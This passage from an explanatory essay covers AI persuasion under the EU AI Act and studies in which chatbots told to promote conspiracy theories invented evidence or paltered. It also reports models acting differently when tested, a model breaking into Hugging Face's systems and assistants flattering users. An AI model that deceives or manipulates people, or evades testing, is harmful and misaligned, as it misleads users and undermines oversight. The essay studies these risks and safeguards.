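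4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The condition about techniques is fairly broad. Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission says that nobody has to intend the manipulation. A system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data could qualify, as could one whose influence people notice but can't resist. But the condition leaves a significant gap for errors. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines exempt a system that misleads people through hallucinations (false statements it generates by mistake) if its provider has warned them about these. The campaign behind the mixed flood might rely on this exemption, since it never asked the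 chatbot to lie.

The requirement of material distortion leaves room for lawful persuasion, because influence meets it only if it has a substantial effect on behaviour. Under the guidelines, an AI system may also appeal to people's emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, its scale and whether it can be reversed. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

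Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system doesn't have to use a subliminal or deceptive technique, but it must materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The guidelines' examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and a therapy chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. A company that exploited it through a companion app could still break Article 5(1)(a), but only if its conduct met all of that provision's conditions.

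### Decisions, not beliefs

Suppose opponents of the tram run the mixed flood, and it convinces Nadia of the false claim that the city will demolish her street to build the line. The consequences under Article 5(1)(a) depend on what she does next.

If she believes the claim but does nothing about it, the ban doesn't apply, because the chatbot hasn't distorted any decision. If the same false belief leads her to vote against the tram, she has made a decision she otherwise wouldn't have made, but one vote on a tram line is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. If the same belief makes her panic and sell her flat for half its value, she suffers serious financial harm and the ban may apply.

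The European Commission's guidelines do mention belief: their description of subliminal techniques includes influence on "value- and opinion-formation" that people are unaware of. But this only helps to show that a system used a forbidden technique, and the conditions about decisions and harm still apply.

Someone could argue that swinging an election by deception harms a whole population, since the Act counts harm to groups. That argument might succeed if the deception led to something like a financial collapse, but it would be hard to prove that the deception decided the election and that the result caused the collapse.

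Other parts of the Act come closer to covering Nadia's vote. The Act classifies AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or voting behaviour as high-risk, with some exceptions. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to manage risks and provide for human oversight. These duties don't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027.

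The Act's focus on decisions and harm has an advantage for free expression. If the Act banned AI systems from causing false beliefs, regulators would have to rule on what people ought to believe about trams, vaccines and God. They mostly avoid this because the test is whether a distorted decision has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The drawback is that a company could slant a whole country's political beliefs over several years without causing any single decision that a regulator could identify as harmful.

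### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's largest fines and interfere most with other people's freedoms. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide how to interpret the bans.

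There seems to be no well-documented fine or order under either ban yet. This is weak evidence about how well the bans work, because enforcement has barely begun. In its 2026 review of the Act, the European Commission noted that the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that countries were still choosing their authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March, seven months after the deadline, the official list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

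National regulators can now require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). They will still have to prove that a chatbot impaired someone's decision. As with Priya's rating of the monarchy, nobody can observe what one person would have thought without the conversation. Regulators would probably do better to rely on evidence about how a system affects large groups, since the Act also covers harm that is only likely.

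### Whether the right depends on the power to break it

A right against manipulation would not lapse just because AI systems became so persuasive that nobody could enforce it. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but this right puts the duty on the manipulator, who can usually refrain. Suppose a company discovers a way of talking that nobody can resist or detect. Its users can't protect themselves and no regulator can catch it, but the company can still choose not to use the method. If it does use it, it wrongs those users, just as a thief wrongs his victim even if the police never find him.

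Enforcement matters more for legal rights than for moral ones. The Covenant requires states to provide an effective remedy for violations, and a right that no court could apply would be of little use to the people who have it. It could even harm them if they thought the law was protecting them and became less careful.

Belief is especially hard to protect through the courts because successful manipulation can change the mind of the person who would have to complain. Tom wouldn't sue the surgeon who implanted his belief that he has a brother, because he is sure he has always had one. The law can partly solve this by letting other people complain on a victim's behalf. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a system breaks the rules can report it, even if it hasn't affected them.

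The principle about impossible duties limits the right in one way. A company whose chatbot answers millions of questions can't avoid influencing people, because every answer has to emphasise some things and leave out others, so it can't have a duty to leave its users' beliefs untouched. But it can avoid lying, hiding who is paying, or leaving out the cost of a tram because its owner wants one, so it can have duties not to do these things.

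Stating the right may also seem to have been pointless until somebody could violate it. A law against making people invisible without their consent would be harmless but pointless until somebody could do it. If the mind were "a sanctuary no power can penetrate", a phrase Shaheed takes from the French political thinker Benjamin Constant, a law against altering beliefs by force might seem equally pointless.

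But Kang never renounced communism, and the UN committee still found a breach of Article 18. Punishing people for what they think, or forcing them to reveal it, doesn't require changing their minds either, so most of the right would still be useful even if factual inviolability were true.

There are also good reasons to state a right before anyone can violate it. Shaheed reports that researchers have created artificial memories in mice, and mentions techniques that control individual neurons with light. Nobody has adapted these techniques to humans. If legislators now banned planting memories in people without their consent, they would face little opposition, because no company yet makes money from it.

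The disadvantage of writing a law early is that its drafters have to guess what violations will look like. The Covenant's drafters exempted persuasion because they were thinking of human persuaders. Their exemption arguably also covers a machine that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes.

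## Which safeguards reduce AI influence

Human rights law and the AI Act do not restrict most persuasion, so Nadia's protection depends largely on how companies build chatbots, what she knows about them, and who checks them. Researchers have tested some safeguards of this kind, and a few work well. But the researchers decided to apply those safeguards, and outside an experiment that decision may belong to whoever is trying to change her mind.

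### Telling a model to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Participants rated their belief again after the conversation. The experiments had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in belief among people who discussed something else. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false.

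The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards, and the model was allowed to invent evidence. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment gave ordinary GPT-4o the same permission, and belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the ordinary model promoted the theory as often as the retrained one did.

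On average, then, the truth was no more persuasive than the misleading case, although large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. This may be partly because it agreed with something they already half believed.

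In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really argue for it. It often started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had about two thirds of the ordinary model's effect.

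The researchers call this experiment exploratory because they hadn't preregistered it. They also recruited its participants separately, so the comparison with the first two experiments isn't randomised, and these participants were about 11 years younger on average. Still, the case against the theories worked about as well as before, which suggests that this group wasn't simply harder to persuade.

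The instruction did not eliminate the effect, and 4.6 points remained. A model that can't invent evidence can still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In the first two experiments, which did not use the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still changed belief by about 11 points when the chatbot was promoting a theory. Checking only whether each claim is true would therefore not catch the summary that left out the tram's costs.

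### Models that refuse

The fourth experiment compared four newer models, each with its maker's normal safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. The table shows what every model in the study did when the researchers told it to promote a theory.

| Model | Tried to promote it | Change in belief, in points | False share of its supporting claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 27% |
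| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 was told to argue for the theory, but it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. So a company can build a very capable model that resists this instruction, although the experiment doesn't show how OpenAI did this. The other three models raised belief substantially. Claude raised belief about as much as Grok with half the share of false claims, so making more false claims doesn't seem to have made a model more persuasive.

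In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points for any model, a rise that could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they would publish than about what they privately believe, though nobody in the study posted anything.

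The accuracy instruction is a few lines of text that whoever deploys the model can leave out, and a campaign that wants to mislead people will do so. It will also leave out limits on speed and length, which removed the AI's advantage when Hackenburg and colleagues tested it against coached debaters. A refusal built into the model is better because it also binds a campaign that rents the model. But the campaign can rent a different model or retrain an open one, which has no supplier to object, and OpenAI can remove the refusal whenever it likes. Costello and colleagues think that if the designers of these systems told their models to mislead, "the models would comply and likely succeed".

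### Corrections

Before leaving, everyone whom a chatbot had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

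It is encouraging that the beliefs could still be changed. But this correction had unusual advantages that a newspaper correcting what a chatbot told Nadia would lack. It came within minutes, participants had to sit through it, and the correcting model had the whole transcript and the persuader's secret instructions.

The correction may also not have undone all the effects of being misled, even though it came straight away. People who heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 points below their starting belief, while those who were misled and then corrected ended about 6 points below. In the second experiment, the drops were 13 and 3 points. The comparison supports this conclusion only loosely, because the correction addressed particular false claims and didn't make a full case against the theory.

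### Warning the user

A different approach is to warn people in advance. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short paragraph to read before they talked to a chatbot, warning them that AI models make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The AI argued against each participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, people who had read the warning changed their views 48% less than people who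 hadn't, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The reduction looks more like a quarter than a half when the results are pooled in points. On a scale of 0 to 100, the warning reduced the shift by about 2 points, while people without a warning moved by about 8 on average. The two results differ because the shift without a warning varied a lot between topics and the two methods weight the topics differently. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, but both experiments were preregistered, and Orchinik and Rand report that they have run no others on this question, so they haven't published only the ones that worked.

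Some participants in the second experiment also learned exactly which position the AI would argue for. This extra information made no detectable difference.

The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. This is reassuring, but a more important concern is that the warning might also make people discount honest answers. In both experiments the chatbot was always trying to persuade people, so nobody was warned and then given a balanced answer. The results therefore can't show whether the warning made people better at noticing slant or just harder to persuade. Suppose a misleading chatbot would shift Nadia's view by 8 points in the wrong direction and an honest one would shift it by 8 points in the right direction. If the warning halves both effects, whether it helps her depends on how many of the chatbots she talks to are honest.

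Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, towards a conspiracy theory or away from it. A lesson that worked by making people distrustful would therefore presumably weaken the good conversations too. Orchinik and Rand agree that researchers still need to test what the warning does to beneficial persuasion.

A longer lesson also worked. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training made them less susceptible to persuasive AI across several scenarios, without reducing their trust in it. The exercise raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Something else about the exercise must have protected them, and it will be hard to design a better one until researchers know what it was.

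The main advantage of preparing users is that it doesn't require the persuader's cooperation. A campaign would be unlikely to include Orchinik and Rand's warning in its pitch, but a school or newspaper can print it. The participants read the warning just before the conversation, so it is unclear how long the protection lasts. Someone who had the lesson at 15 may not think of it at 40, when an assistant she has used for years says something about an election.

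A powerful agent could also use the method for its own ends. A government that runs the schools could teach children that foreign chatbots manipulate people, and say nothing about its own. If warnings work by making people resist whatever they hear next, this one would make the children resist true claims from foreign chatbots as well as false ones.

### Labels

Labelling requires much less of the user, and many policymakers favour it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read a policy message with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. The labels had no significant effect on how much people's views changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so few had overlooked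 or doubted the labels.

Earlier results were mixed, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people thought an AI adviser less competent than a human one but were just as willing to use its advice. The results probably differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since a person can rate an argument lower because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

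Other experiments support the more pessimistic result. Everyone in Costello and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI and were told in the consent form that its information might be inaccurate. Participants in the 2024 election experiment also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have done better because it told people what to watch for, whereas a label only tells them who wrote the text. This is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in other ways. One used written messages and the other used conversations.

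Labels still have some use. They let Nadia find out whom to complain about, help researchers see how much AI-written material is in circulation, and don't disadvantage honest chatbots. But they don't make persuasion less effective, so a campaign could fully comply with a labelling law and still influence people as much as before.

### What the companies have promised

The largest AI companies publish documents that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion among those dangers.

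OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk and graded it on a scale from low to critical. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category. OpenAI had decided to track only capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. The company kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and promised to continue investigating influence operations.

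This reasoning is consistent, since a conversation that moves someone's opinion by 10 points doesn't kill anyone, and most of the effect is gone within a year. But OpenAI chose the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that persuasion could easily be impossible to stop or undo once it has started. The experiments on correction are some evidence against this, since those beliefs reversed within minutes. But they don't address the case he seems to have in mind, where the persuader is so strong that no one is in a position to make the correction.

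Fortune (2025) reported a separate complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. FAR.AI used fine-tuning to remove GPT-4o's safeguards. Removing them made little difference because the ordinary model was just as willing to promote conspiracy theories, but removing them from a model like GPT-5.2 could matter a great deal.

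OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines tiers of capability for the other three but not for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may be better than testing a model beforehand. This has some merit, because how much an influence operation achieves depends heavily on whether it can find an audience, which no test of the model alone will reveal. But OpenAI does the monitoring itself, on its own customers.

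OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describe changes aimed at cyber capabilities and at controlling AI systems during development. In October, the company revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. One of the document's five values is now human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

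In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause harm on a severe scale. The company may then release the model only after deciding that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

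Google DeepMind has also published its tests and released all the materials, so other researchers can run them on any model. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues as the basis for testing Gemini 3 Pro. In those studies, a model's success at manipulating people on one subject didn't predict its success on another, and models were least successful on health. A company therefore can't clear a model by testing it on only one subject, such as investments.

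Yet Gemini 3 Pro also promoted conspiracy theories in 88% of Costello and colleagues' conversations, mostly with false claims. This doesn't breach Google DeepMind's framework, because a few hundred people believing the moon landing was faked isn't severe harm. A threshold for severe harm therefore doesn't restrict much of the persuasion a model can do.

Anthropic guides its Claude models with a "constitution" of principles, which CNA compares to OpenAI's Model Spec. In the same experiment, these principles didn't stop Claude Opus 4.6 from promoting the theories when its instructions allowed it to lie. It promoted them almost every time and raised belief by 23 points.

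All these rules are weakest when the company itself is the persuader. Google DeepMind says that background checks and access restrictions are adequate against misuse by insiders, and it requires safeguards against manipulative misuse only before releasing a model to outsiders. The checks and restrictions may be enough to stop a rogue employee, but they wouldn't stop a decision by the company's leaders, because the people who judge whether the risk is acceptable work for the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, also criticises its reliance on internal judgement. OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it decides that a release warrants them. Either company can also rewrite its rules, as OpenAI did in 2025.

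### Checks from outside

If the supplier can't be trusted to restrain itself, outsiders need to be able to find out what its system does. Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment was in effect an audit that no company had ordered. The researchers paid for access as any customer could, and found that three leading models would lie for an operator and one mostly wouldn't. Princeton's study of ChatGPT's election answers worked in a similar way.

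Outsiders of this kind can test only the version of a system that a company currently offers. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with a newer version while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data. Outsiders would probably also miss a chatbot that slanted its answers only for undecided voters, or only in the last days before an election. Auditors with access to a system's hidden instructions, training goals and update history could catch much more of this.

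Companies will object that such access exposes trade secrets, but auditors could sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. A harder problem is that AI models may behave differently when tested, which OpenAI lists among the risks it is researching. The most serious objection is that auditors have to decide what counts as slant, so a government that appoints them gains influence over what chatbots tell people about it. It would be safer to have several auditors who publish their methods and results but can't order a company to change an answer. This would weaken enforcement, but a company whose chatbot was found to favour one candidate would still face pressure to explain why.

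Access to rival sources is a safeguard that doesn't require an auditor. Research on propaganda suggested that the most important reason indoctrination works is a lack of such sources, and the correction experiments show that a second source can reverse a false belief. The results on social media posts also suggest that corrections would spread further than the conspiracy theories they address.

But participants had to listen to their corrections, while half the Beijing students with free access to foreign news never tried it. Rivals may also share a fault, as chatbots from different companies do when they all agree with their users. Opponents will hear and answer a campaign's lie about the tram in a television advertisement, but they may never know if its chatbot tells Nadia in a private conversation that the city is going to demolish her street. A law could require campaigns to publish their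 chatbots' instructions and a sample of anonymised conversations, so that opponents and journalists could see the claims and answer them.

Nadia could also have her own AI assistant follow the conversation and check the other side's claims. Unlike her, it could keep up with 37 claims in 14 minutes. The model that corrected the conspiracy theories did almost the same job well, but it was instructed to persuade, and her assistant would not be. Paltering would also be harder for her assistant to catch than lies. It would have to read the consultant's report to detect that the summary omits the cost of the tram.

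Such an assistant is itself a powerful agent. Its supplier chooses its defaults and can update it overnight, and if Nadia lets it do all her checking, the supplier gains the influence that the campaign has lost. The assistant may also flatter her, and challenge only the claims she already dislikes. She therefore has good reason to get it from a company with no stake in the persuasion, and to have it show her the sources so that she can check a few herself. She would still be trusting it, much as she trusts her doctor, but she can get a second opinion from another assistant, whereas she can't choose who argues with her when she uses the campaign's chatbot.
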